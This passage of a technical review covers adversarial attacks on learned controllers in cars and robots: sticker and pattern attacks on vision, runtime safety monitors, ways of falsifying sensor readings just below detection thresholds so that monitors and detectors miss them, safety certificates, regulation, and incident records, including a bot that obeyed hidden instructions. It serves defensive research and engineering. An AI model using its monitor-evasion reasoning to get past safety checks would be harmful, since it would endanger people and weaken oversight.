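The published figures did not predict which attacks would work on the four cars. FTE had the best record on research models and had fooled one unidentified car on sale in its original tests, but it failed against all four. RP₂ had the worst record on research models but fooled one of the four cars every time.

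Three runs are too few to be sure of any single combination, because an attack that works 60 per cent of the time would still fail all three about once in sixteen times. But the stickers failed in all 84 runs across the other 28 combinations, so it is very unlikely that they often work on these cars, at least at walking speed and in bright sun.

The weakness in sign recognition still matters because, although a driver may notice that a stop sign is missing from the display, a car that relied on the same recognition to stop by itself would not detect the error. The test measured only the display, so it does not show whether any of the four cars would have failed to brake.

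### Why remembering a sign helps against one attack and not another

To find out why so many attacks failed, Wang, Xie and colleagues showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds. They then removed the sign, waited for up to a minute and drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. They had stored its type and position and kept both until they had passed the spot, however long that took. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds after it disappears from view.

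A car with this kind of memory needs to recognise a sign only once. To hide the sign, an attack must succeed at every look, where a look is the time the car needs to recognise a sign and store it. To create a false sign, an attack needs to succeed only once. If each look is independent and the attack succeeds with probability x at each of m looks, the chances are

hiding a real sign: xᵐ

creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

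These cars could store a sign in one second. At 5 miles an hour, a car takes about 20 seconds to cover 45 metres, so it has about 20 one-second chances to store the sign, compared with four at 25 miles an hour.

| Looks | Hiding a sign, 90% success at each look | Creating a false sign, 10% success at each look |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 34% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

With 20 looks, even a strong hiding attack nearly always fails, while even a weak attack with a false sign nearly always works. The table also suggests that hiding a sign was harder in the car park than it would be in traffic, because the researchers drove slowly for safety. This gave the cars about five times as many looks at the sign as they would have had at 25 miles an hour.

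Real looks are not independent, because a sticker that fools the detector at 15 metres will probably also fool it at 14 in the same light. If every look had the same result, hiding would succeed 90 per cent of the time and creating a false sign 10 per cent, however many looks there were. The real success rates lie between these figures and those for independent looks, and depend on whether the attack fails at some distance.

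An attack that hides a road sign in single images can be much less likely to hide it for a car's whole approach. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested one such attack, RP₂, at different distances on the detector it was designed for. It hid the sign in every image taken from 25 to 30 metres away, but in only 10 per cent of those taken from 5 to 10 metres. Its average across distances was 56.8 per cent. When they allowed for the driving system's memory of earlier detections and for ordinary driving speeds, its chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach was 6.6 per cent. The same comparison for two other attacks showed a fall from 87.1 to 45.1 per cent for SIB and from 47.5 to 5.2 per cent for FTE.

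The researchers did the same calculation for false signs made with the SIB method. These succeeded 87.6 per cent of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, and 64.2 per cent when transferred to other detectors, compared with 12.4 per cent for the transferred hiding attack. A false stop sign can make a car brake hard in moving traffic, so it may be the more urgent risk. However, the researchers did not test false signs on the four cars, and their prediction that these would work is based only on the formula and on tests on research models.

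Memory cannot fully explain why attacks failed on real cars. The one car that did not remember stop signs resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car whose stop-sign display failed did have a memory. The attacks may also have failed because the detectors in these cars differ too much from the substitute models the researchers used to compute the stickers. Wang, Xie and colleagues present memory as one potential major factor and do not settle what the other causes are.

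### Systems that drive directly from images

An end-to-end system replaces some or all of the separate programs with one network that turns sensor data into a path or steering commands. It may have no separate list of objects that persists through a few bad images. Sahu and colleagues used their ghost-object attack to lower one such system's driving score from 100 to about 1. They also simulated the blur caused by the sound-wave attack on a camera's image stabiliser.

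When every image was blurred, the Transfuser system's score fell from 100 to 0.13. It completed 65 per cent of the route, with penalties equivalent to about twelve collisions with other vehicles. Blurring every eleventh image lowered the score to 36, the score that two such collisions would give. The second system, Interfuser, left its lane and got stuck after 9 per cent of the route when every image was blurred. When only every eleventh image was blurred, it finished the route and scored 70, the score for running one red light.

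Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's better results to a built-in safety controller that restricts its actions. The continuous blur was plainly visible, so it isn't a small change in the sense used in the earlier proofs. Both systems use a laser scanner as well as cameras, and although the attacks did not tamper with the scanner, it did not keep either car safe.

They also built a program to detect the attacks. It compares the partly overlapping views of three cameras, then compares each set of images with the previous one. A false object or a coloured stripe should create a mismatch between neighbouring cameras or successive images. The detector classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 without an attack. It takes 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a graphics processor, which is easily fast enough to run while driving.

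A detector that raises no false alarms on 1,780 clean samples could still raise many in use. If its true false-alarm rate were 0.17 per cent, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of raising none in a test of that size. At 20 images a second, that rate would produce about 120 false alarms an hour.

A bigger limitation is that the detector was trained on examples of the same three attacks. Sahu and colleagues also tried two methods that learn only what normal images look like. These recognised blur perfectly but could not tell images with ghost objects from clean ones. The detector trained on attacks might do better on an unfamiliar one, but the researchers did not test that or try an attack designed to evade it. They also did not connect the detector to the car, but suggest that later work could use its alarm to trigger a safe stop.

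### Stripes and stereo cameras

A car with two cameras side by side can measure distance as two eyes do. The closer an object is, the more its position differs between the two images. The program looks for the shift that best matches a patch of the left image to the right image, then uses that shift to calculate the distance.

If the distance in metres is 210 divided by the shift in pixels, a van 7 metres away has a shift of 30 pixels. If stripes on the van repeat every 10 pixels, the two images match just as well at a shift of 40 pixels, which would put the van at 5.25 metres, or at 20 pixels, which would put it at 10.5 metres. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes formally how a repeating pattern makes the images match about equally well at all shifts that differ by a whole number of repeats.

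*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) describes a test in which University of Florida researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The driving system in the car behind underestimated its distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional matching programs and AI models. Fences and other objects with regular patterns can cause the error without an attacker.

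This is closer to a system-level result than most work on depth estimation, because the error reached the point where the car would act on it. The university gives no figures for how often that happened. Its example involves unnecessary braking, which endangers the traffic behind. The researchers say that patterns can shift the depth estimate in either direction. A pattern that makes an obstacle look further away could cause a direct collision.

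The university also reports that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, but placing one may take some skill. In *DepthVanish*, simply repeating a texture inside a patch had almost no effect. The program estimated an object's distance as 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7.

The Florida team changed the conventional programs to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing the wrong match. They also modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. They tested these defences in simulation and with a real vehicle. Their approach removes a cause of the error, unlike adversarial training, which adds examples of the error to the training data.

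An attacker can tamper with the camera instead of the scene. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) examines scratches on a camera lens that turn light into streaks, which shift the estimated distance of an approaching vehicle by day and night. The attack also worked on a stereo camera with only one scratched lens. Adversarial training did not stop it, because the researchers could recompute the scratches for the newly trained model. These results concern errors in estimated distance and position, so they are evidence of component-level success.

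### What an intruder could do that a sticker cannot

Most of these tests are about attackers who stay outside the car. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) narrowed 9,748 search results to 21 papers highly relevant to attacks on whole vehicles. They define a system-level attack as one that manipulates the vehicle's surroundings, so their definition excludes an intruder who alters data inside the car. In Shen and colleagues' review, only 6 of 54 attacks used access to the inside of the system, such as through malware or a compromised software module.

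An intruder on the link between camera and computer can compute a new change for each image, which avoids most of the problems that make stickers fail. At 25 miles an hour, a car's camera takes about 80 images over the last 45 metres before a sign. If the intruder's changes had a 99.9 per cent chance of hiding the sign in each image, independently of the others, there would be a 92 per cent chance that the detector missed it in all 80. Even if the detector recognised the sign in one image, a tracker that requires four detections in a row would not register it.

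The memory that protects cars from stickers could also help an intruder create a false sign. One second of altered images might be enough to store the sign, and the car would then remember it until it had passed the sign's supposed location. If the intruder stopped altering images once the sign was stored, a program that checked the current images for tampering would find nothing wrong.

An intruder who compromises a module inside the system could send the prediction and planning programs a false list of objects, which would bypass the detector and possibly the tracker. In their review, Shen and colleagues found no attacks on these programs in modular systems, even though errors there affect driving more directly. They also point out that no study they reviewed had attacked the connections that deliver map updates or let a remote operator take control of a stranded car.

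Some protections would still apply. A car may check its camera data against radar or a laser scanner, although this did not protect the systems that Sahu and colleagues tested. It may also have an emergency brake that uses different data, or a driver who is paying attention. None of the tests described here fed altered images into the data path of a car on sale, so there is no measured success rate to compare with the 6.67 per cent for stickers.

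An intruder would gain less from stealing a copy of the detector than from being able to change its input. Wang, Xie and colleagues calculated that stickers designed with full knowledge of the detector still had only a 5 to 45 per cent chance of hiding a stop sign from a car that stores its earlier detections.

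## Tests of safeguards outside the learned controller

An intruder who can alter every camera image may be able to make a learned controller choose a dangerous action, so engineers also put safeguards outside the controller. Sahu and colleagues, for example, attributed one driving system's better results under attack to its built-in safety controller.

### How a monitor hands over control

A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks what the learned controller is about to do. Engineers usually pair it with a fallback controller, which is simple enough to analyse fully and may do little more than brake or hold a position. The combination has the name Simplex architecture, and a typical version works like this:

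1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state to which this action would lead.
3. If the fallback could still keep the machine safe from that state, the monitor lets the action through.
4. If it could not, the monitor blocks the action and hands control to the fallback.
5. The monitor returns control once the machine is well away from danger.

A safeguard needs to check whether the system can still avoid danger from the next state, as well as whether that state is safe. A car 10 metres from a wall has not hit anything, but if it needs 12 metres to stop, it can no longer avoid a collision. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, calls it a common error to confuse safe states with recoverable ones.

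The safety argument rests on the monitor and the fallback, so it doesn't require proving anything about the neural network. It still holds if an intruder has changed the network's weights or training settings, provided that the monitor receives true readings and the intruder can't tamper with it.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a real pendulum that a motor keeps upright. They calculated an index that is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of a region from which the fallback should be able to recover. The fallback takes over at 1 and returns control only when the index drops below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching. To save computing time, their monitor checks only the present state and skips the prediction. They accepted this because their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious,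 but they warn that one bad command could in principle carry a machine past the point of recovery.

### Training the monitor and the fallback

Engineers can estimate the recoverable region for a pendulum, but this is much harder for a walking robot. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, trained both the monitor and the fallback instead. They started with simulated runs in which the original controller kept the machine safe. A search program then made small changes to the machine's state in these runs to find ones that would make it fall over or break a flight limit under that controller.

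The researchers used the results to train a detector, which classifies states as safe or unsafe, and an auxiliary policy, which takes over when the detector finds an unsafe state. The table shows some of their 20 controllers.

| Controller | Unsafe runs, random shifts | Unsafe runs, directed search | Attacks on the original controller that the safeguard stopped | Reduction in unsafe states when the search targeted the protected controller |
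|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (A2C training) | 0.17% | 1.26% | 82.6% | 66.2% |
| Humanoid | 0.38% | 2.00% | 91.9% | 22.9% |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | 0.01% | 2.60% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Pendulum | 0.03% | 8.72% | 100% | 100% |

The humanoid's safeguard stopped 92 per cent of attacks on the original controller. But when the search targeted the controller and safeguard together, it found only 23 per cent fewer unsafe states than before. A safeguard that stops old attacks may therefore be much less effective against an attacker who prepares for it.

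For the walking robots, the unsafe states were very close to safe ones, with shifts of 0.001 to 0.02 in each value. For the F-16, the search covered the task's whole range of starting conditions, including altitudes from 3,272 to 3,636 feet, so the unsafe states could be farther from safe ones.

These shifts move the machine itself, as a bump or a gust of wind would, and the detector receives accurate readings of its new state. The results therefore don't show what happens when an intruder falsifies the readings. Xiong and colleagues also don't guarantee safety, because the system may be unable to recover from some states and the detector learned only from attacks the search found.

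### Monitors in recent tests

Nesti and colleagues also tested a small rover in a corridor. The rover's monitor and fallback ran in a protected part of the computer with no internet access, and they limited its speed near walls and obstacles. The researchers imitated an intruder in the network's software by doubling the network's speed commands, which raised their limit from 1 to 2 metres a second. The monitor slowed the rover several times, and the rover reached the end of the course without an emergency stop.

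The researchers had kept the safety zones at the rover's sides small, partly because the network could not command more than 1 metre a second. The simulated attack removed that limit, so the original safety argument could not fully account for the result. The attack did not tamper with the laser scanner, so the monitor always received the true distances.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, tested a safety layer for a simulated car that finds obstacles by analysing the geometry of laser measurements. To make the network miss a parked obstacle, they replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road. Without the safety layer, the car hit the obstacle in all ten runs. With it, the car stopped in time in all ten.

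The same layer was too cautious when the obstacle was in the next lane. The unprotected car finished all ten runs, but the protected car finished only one because it kept making emergency stops. When the researchers let the safety layer use the network's estimate of the lane positions, it finished seven.

This improvement may give an intruder a way to attack. The proof that the new design is as safe as the old one covers cases where obstacle detection fails but lane detection works. Both functions use the same sensor data, so one altered image could disrupt both. Bansal and colleagues exclude that case from their guarantee, and they assume throughout that every sensor works correctly and every obstacle stands still.

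A monitor also has to act early enough for the fallback to help. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes a monitor that switches a walking humanoid to a balancing policy when it predicts a fall or its prediction is too uncertain. Under the strongest disturbances, high-confidence warnings came an average of 0.58 seconds before the robot's torso hit the ground. The monitor reduced failures when sensor readings were noisy or missing, but no attacker chose those errors.

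### When the monitor reads a false sensor

Running the monitor on separate hardware protects its software, but the monitor can still receive false readings. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of ways to make computer-controlled machines resilient, notes that the Simplex design mainly protects the controller and its built-in software.

Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 12 metres to stop. It is 10 metres from an obstacle, but an altered sensor reports 14. The learned controller proposes to keep going. A monitor that reads the same sensor calculates that the car has 2 metres to spare and approves the proposal.

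If the sensor keeps adding 4 metres, the monitor won't brake until the true distance is 8 metres, and the car will hit the obstacle at about 7 metres a second. With true readings, the monitor would brake at 12 metres and the car would stop just in time.

One solution is a larger margin, but this works only if there is a limit to how much the intruder can change the reported distance. If the intruder can add at most 4 metres, the monitor can brake whenever the reported distance falls to 16 metres. The car then also brakes 4 metres early when nobody is attacking it.

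An authenticated channel protects each reading with a secret-key code, so an intruder on the link can't change it unnoticed. Many cars lack this protection. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the standard in-vehicle network does not authenticate messages because authentication requires extra computation and bandwidth is limited. Authentication doesn't help if the intruder holds the key or if the sensor itself produces the false reading, as in the attacks on touch sensors in *PhantomTac*.

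The car could also use an independent second sensor. If that sensor correctly reports 10 metres, a monitor that always uses the shorter distance will brake. But an intruder who controls either sensor can make it report 1 metre and stop the car, which could cause a crash on a motorway. With three sensors, the monitor can use the middle reading, so an intruder who controls only one sensor can't hide an obstacle or fake one. This works only if the intruder can't reach two of the sensors through the same breach.

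### Acting safely without knowing which sensor is false

In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) tested a safety filter on a real drone that had to stay inside a square zone 6 metres wide. The filter changes each command by the smallest amount that should keep the drone inside. The program received two copies of each position and speed reading, and the researchers falsified one copy of one position reading.

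With an ordinary safety filter, the drone left the zone when the false reading was constant, scaled down or shifted by 1.5 metres, but not in the fourth attack, which added random noise to the reading. The researchers' new filter assumes that at most one of the eight readings is false, works out every position and speed that would then fit the recent data, and chooses a command that is safe for all of them. With this filter, the drone returned to the zone and continued its flight.

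When no command is safe for every possible state, the drone receives an order to stop moving. The two copies came from the same flight computer and were identical before the attack. Two separate sensors would disagree slightly even without an intruder, making the filter's task harder.

Al-Eryani proves how much information a monitor needs to keep a system safe without interrupting it unnecessarily. If an attacker can falsify q measurement channels, the monitor must be able to determine the system's state from the channels that remain after any 2q are removed. If all the sensors measure the same distance, the monitor needs at least 2q + 1 of them.

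The number is 2q because the false channels are unknown. If one sensor reports 10 metres and another reports 14, either could be wrong. Both explanations need only one false sensor and fit the data equally well, so no computation can tell them apart without a reading from a third sensor.

The proof assumes that the readings contain no random noise and that the monitor has a correct model of the system. Noise makes the guarantee probabilistic but does not reduce the number of channels required.

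The requirement is weaker if the monitor needs to know only part of the state. Al-Eryani simulated a mobile network with six cells and eight measurement channels, in which a learned controller managed the load. The monitor could tolerate one false channel if safety depended on the load in every cell, and three if it depended only on the total load.

Trusted channels helped even more. When three channels that the attacker could not influence were enough to reveal the whole state, it could be recovered even if all six others were false. Two neighbouring trusted channels gave better protection than two far apart, so spreading out the protected sensors could be a worse arrangement.

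Even with too few channels, a monitor can act on the most dangerous state that fits the data. In one simulated attack, this kept the load deviation to 58 per cent of the safety limit, while a monitor that accepted the attacker's preferred explanation let it reach 53 times the limit. A simple monitor that fitted one estimate to all the readings also kept the system within its limit. An attacker can still trigger the cautious monitor's fallback by pushing the system close enough to danger.

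### Comparing readings with a physical model

A system can try to detect false readings instead of tolerating them. If a car is 20 metres from an obstacle and approaching at 12 metres a second, its sensor should report about 18.8 metres a tenth of a second later. A detector compares this prediction with the actual reading and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold, which makes a sudden jump to 24 metres easy to notice.

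Gradual falsification is harder to detect because the false readings also affect the predictions. Suppose a program predicts a car's position in its lane, then corrects its estimate by a tenth of the difference between each reading and the prediction. It raises an alarm if that difference exceeds 0.2 metres. An intruder who keeps every difference just below the threshold can shift the estimate by about 0.02 metres per reading, or about 1 metre after 50 readings, which takes 2.5 seconds at 20 readings a second.

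Halving the threshold would double this time, but sensor noise would then trigger more false alarms. In *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026) analyse this trade-off for an attacker who controls every sensor and wants to remain undetected. They derive a condition under which such an attacker can cause no more estimation error than ordinary disturbances do. That condition rarely holds if the threshold is high enough to prevent all false alarms.

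The effect of an attack also depends on whether the machine's errors shrink on their own. If an error in the lane example shrank by 10 per cent at each step, the attack could never shift the estimate by more than 0.2 metres. But a car doesn't return to the lane centre when nobody is steering. Stafström and colleagues prove that the error can grow without limit in an unstable system, and give an example in which false readings disable a safety filter that relies on the usual error limit.

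ud din and Ahmed tested seven monitors on a simulated small electric vehicle travelling at 20 kilometres an hour. The intruder had no model of the vehicle or its monitors and falsified only the reported distance from the lane centre. The vehicle moved up to 1.25 metres sideways, when 0.9 metres was enough to leave the lane, and was outside the lane for 9.2 seconds of a 9.6-second attack.

The researchers set each monitor to raise false alarms on 1 per cent of normal samples. During the attack, every monitor raised alarms on less than 2.4 per cent of samples. In the comparisons they report, cruder attacks triggered alarms on 66 to 100 per cent of samples. The result depends on the intruder having recorded normal driving under similar conditions.

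A 1 per cent false-alarm rate would be far too high if every alarm stopped the vehicle. The simulation produced 1,000 samples a second, so a monitor that checked them all would raise about ten false alarms a second. A practical system would have to wait for an unusual number of alarms before stopping the vehicle. Over the whole attack, a rate of 1 per cent would produce about 96 alarms and a rate of 2.4 per cent about 230. The system might detect that difference, but the vehicle would probably be outside its lane by then.

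Engineers can measure false alarms by running a detector on normal data. Missed attacks are harder to measure because, as *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) points out, representative attack data are scarce. The seven monitors would have looked excellent in a test with only the cruder attacks.

Checking sensor readings against physical laws can expose some false readings that checking each sensor separately would miss. If 100 people enter an empty corridor and 60 leave, 40 should still be inside. An intruder who falsifies only the exit counter makes the counts inconsistent, but one who controls all the counters can make the false counts agree. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) describes this limit for crowd sensors. Each compromised device gives the intruder another way to hide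 false data, and the conservation law rules out only a fixed number of those ways.

### Certificates of safety

A safety certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can make a particular controller reach an unsafe state within a stated number of steps. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) presents a method for producing such certificates and tests it on simulated cars that drive using images.

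Each car's controller has two neural networks. One estimates the positions of other vehicles from the image, and the other uses those positions to score each possible action.

Like the search for the smallest dangerous disturbance, the method simulates every action an attacker could trigger and continues from the resulting states. It finds those actions for a perturbation budget ε by calculating how far an altered image could shift the estimated positions, and then the range of scores each action could receive. If no action sequence of the chosen length leads to an unsafe state, the method certifies ε and tries a larger budget.

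Suppose an attacker could set the score for staying in the lane anywhere between 6 and 8, for braking between 5 and 7, and for accelerating between 2 and 4. The car always picks the action with the highest score. The attacker might make it brake, but cannot make it accelerate, because staying in the lane always scores at least 6. The method can therefore ignore every future that begins with accelerating.

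This greatly reduces the number of states the method has to examine. A car with five possible actions has about 30 billion possible sequences of 15 decisions. The tests covered sequences of 5, 10 and 15 decisions, and for 15 decisions the method examined less than 0.001 per cent of the possible states.

The certified budget is safe under the method's assumptions, but it may be smaller than the true limit because the calculated ranges can include scores no attack could produce. The method gave no useful certificate for controllers with ordinary training. Adversarial training gave the best balance between certified safety and normal driving when it also taught the first network to estimate positions correctly from altered images. The adversarial training used changes of 1, 2 or 3 brightness levels out of 255.

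The certificate does not cover larger changes or later decisions. Fifteen decisions take only three quarters of a second for a car that makes 20 a second, but 15 seconds for a controller that makes one a second. The proof also holds only if the starting state is known and the simulator correctly predicts the result of each action. To renew its certificate while driving, a car would have to get the new starting state from its sensors, whose readings the intruder may have falsified.

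A certificate also applies to only one set of weights. If an intruder edits the weights, or changes a training setting before the next retraining, the old certificate no longer applies to the controller in use. The certificate also doesn't cover an intruder who replaces the steering command after the network outputs it.

### Checking data, weights and settings

Integrity checks can detect many of the changes that a certificate does not cover. A program computes a file's fingerprint, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. The developer signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and the machine verifies the signature before it loads the file. The same check can protect training data, weights, hyperparameters and the training program. If an intruder lowered the discount factor in a signed settings file from 0.99 to 0.95, the signature would no longer match.

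If an intruder changes the data before the developer signs it, the developer will sign a false record. Digge and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker writes a complete false history of a machine. To stop an attack like this, each sensor would have to sign its readings as it takes them.

A signature shows who approved a file, not whether its contents are safe. An intruder who controls an authorised account may be able to sign a malicious update like the one in *Stable but Unsafe*. A second approver and fixed limits on each setting would make such an attack harder, but the limits have to be chosen for safety as well as stability.

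Online learners are harder to check because their weights are supposed to change. A fingerprint can protect the learning program and its settings, but it can't distinguish a useful update from a poisoned one. Engineers can instead let the system learn on a copy, test each new version before using it and keep the last approved version for recovery. Testing would delay useful updates, and a poisoned version might still pass.

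Files can also change in memory after the machine has loaded them. In Nesti and colleagues' systems, the software that separates the two parts can monitor the less trusted part from outside, shut it down if it behaves abnormally and restore a clean backup. Nesti and colleagues describe this feature but did not test it.

An intact model can still choose the wrong action. Al-Eryani finds that the security rules for a widely used mobile-network design protect models and training data but do not check whether an action suits the network's current state. A compromised application with valid permissions could keep issuing harmful commands. A runtime monitor can block such commands whatever their cause, so it complements integrity checks, but it needs accurate readings.

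### What standards and law require

UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to address cybersecurity before they can get approval for new vehicle types. A manufacturer has to show that it identifies, assesses and manages risks during development, production and later use, according to ud din and Ahmed. The engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 provides a method for assessing those risks that combines the severity of the possible harm with the feasibility of the attack. Feasibility depends on factors such as the knowledge, time and equipment the attacker needs.

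Ud din and Ahmed applied this method to their lane-keeping attack, which received a high feasibility rating. A similar attack that required confidential design data received a low rating. An assessment that considers only attackers with inside knowledge could therefore underestimate the risk.

The standard calculation also gave the new attack and four cruder ones the same maximum risk score, even though the monitors detected the cruder ones far more often. The researchers propose including measured detection rates in the score. That would help engineers compare known attacks, but it would not show how well a monitor detects untested ones.

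Bansal and colleagues write that certification standards, such as those for road vehicles and aircraft software, prohibit a safety layer from relying on unverifiable information from a learned component. Their design departs from that rule under stated conditions. The rule limits how errors can spread from the learned component, but it doesn't stop an intruder from falsifying a sensor that both the component and the safety layer read.

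Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. They can use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve robustness. Providers of systems that keep learning must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs.

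The article can apply to a learned controller used as a safety component in an electricity supply. It does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval laws, but EU lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they add rules on AI under those laws.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, the rules for high-risk uses such as electricity supply were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Companies should check the current version of the Act before relying on the original dates.

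Guidance for industrial control is less binding. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise operators of industrial equipment to keep people responsible for oversight and to plan for safe operation when the AI fails.

The AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they define in advance. But Article 15 does not specify a perturbation budget, the number of sensors an attacker may control, how long a system must stay safe under attack, or how many attacks a detector may miss. One company could test a grid controller against random noise and another against an intruder who knows its weights, and both could argue that their controllers had an appropriate level of robustness.

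## Incident records and what intruders can already do

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far, using simulated machines, their own robots or borrowed cars. Public records of AI failures contain very few attacks by anyone else. There appears to be no confirmed case in which deliberately perturbing an AI system's input injured a person or damaged a machine.

### A search of six databases

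Tuovinen and Halunen, in *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, looked for real cases in six public databases in November 2023. Four collect cases involving AI. The largest, AIAAIC, had about 1,400 entries, and the AI Incident Database had about 650. The other two, a US government catalogue of weaknesses that attackers have exploited and a European database of cyber incidents, cover computer security in general.

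In the larger databases, they searched for words such as "adversarial", "hack" and "poison", then read the results by hand. A case had to meet four conditions:

- A reliable source reported it as a real event.
- Somebody deliberately exploited a weakness.
- It caused demonstrable harm.
- The weakness was in an AI component, not in ordinary software.

Six incidents met all four conditions. Another 27 fully met three conditions and partly met the fourth. Most of these 27 were demonstrations by people who meant no harm. The records of eight more incidents had too little detail to judge. None of these incidents came from the two general security databases.

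| Incident | What the attackers did | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, a Twitter bot that learned from its users | Provoked it with inflammatory messages | Users saw hate speech |
| Facebook's filter for false claims about COVID-19 | Made small changes to posts | Users saw disinformation |
| remoteli.io, a Twitter bot | Hid instructions in messages to it | The bot obeyed strangers |
| TikTok's video filter | Uploaded many versions of a suicide video | Users saw the video |
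| A Chinese local tax system with face recognition | Hijacked the camera | $77 million in fraudulent invoices |
| PyTorch, a software library for machine learning | Replaced a component with malicious code | An unknown number of people downloaded it |

The PyTorch case hardly meets the fourth condition, because the attackers replaced ordinary software that was part of an AI tool. None of the other five involved a controller. The Facebook users fooled a filter with small changes, but people can make edits like that by hand. Tay was an online learner, and its users poisoned it without breaking in. The tax fraud is the closest to an attack on a sensor link, although the fraudsters didn't need to keep their changes small.

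### What the records may miss

Tuovinen and Halunen think attacks on AI components are probably still uncommon, but they give three reasons their search may have missed some. Companies may hide attacks to protect their reputations, reports may sit in private databases, and the search terms may not match the wording of the reports.

Attacks on learned controllers may be especially hard to recognise. After a crash, an investigator might find that no part had broken and that the steering command came from the policy, and conclude that the policy made a mistake. To prove that somebody altered the images, the investigator would need both the original images and the ones the policy received. For a network like Wu and colleagues', at 20 images a second, each set would take up about 11 gigabytes an hour.

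People who discover a weakness may also have nowhere to report it. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 per cent had no channel for such reports. Only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks in their policies. These companies sell models, applications and training tools, so the figures may differ for carmakers and grid operators.

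### Newer counts

The AI Incident Database held 1,366 distinct incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites yearly counts from Stanford University's AI Index, which rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The paper calls these counts severe underestimates, because admitting failures hurts companies and the law requires them to report only serious ones.

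A larger incident count does not necessarily mean more attacks. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 incidents from the same database, all involving AI products in use. Unreliable outputs and bias were the most common failures, and the paper argues that academic research often focuses too much on adversarial attacks. Piao and colleagues found that most public incidents concern content safety, such as harmful text. But journalists, users and researchers submit these incidents, and they are much more likely to encounter an offensive chatbot than a falsified sensor reading.

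*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) finds that, after a decade of research, there is a "striking absence" of documented cases in which malicious attackers used changes computed from a model's gradients to cause harm in working products. For AI agents, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) similarly reports an extensive academic literature but relatively few documented incidents.

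Some lists of real-world attacks look longer because they include research. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases mainly from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the US research organisation MITRE. In some of these cases, academics attacked real products without malice. Such attacks prove the product was vulnerable, but not that anyone else would want to attack it.

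### Stuxnet and Triton

The nearest precedents are two attacks on industrial plants that had no learned controller. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Ralph Langner, an industrial security specialist who analysed the code, found that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and raised the pressure, so the plant appeared to be running normally.

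In 2017, the Triton malware targeted the safety system meant to shut down a refinery outside the United States in an emergency. According to charges the US Justice Department made public in 2022, the intruders designed the malware to let the plant run unsafely while it appeared normal. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety system shut the plant down twice.

Stuxnet and Triton show that attackers have been willing to break into a plant and interfere with its readings or safeguards. They are weak evidence about small perturbations, because Stuxnet replaced whole readings with old ones and Triton changed the safety system's program.

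### Why an intruder may not need a perturbation

Stuxnet's makers could already command the valves and motors, so they did not need to trick a controller into doing it. An intruder with enough access to alter a car's camera images may also be able to send steering commands, in which case computing a subtle change to every image would be wasted effort.

Sanabria's rule of thumb in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) is that attackers don't do extra work unless something forces them to. He is writing mainly about criminals who want easy money. Stuxnet took a lot of work, so the rule is a poor guide to governments that want to sabotage a particular plant.

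Adam Gleave, then a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said in MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* (2020) that breaking a learning system by adding a small amount of noise "doesn't seem realistic". He was more worried about attackers who behave strangely in front of the system without changing its data.

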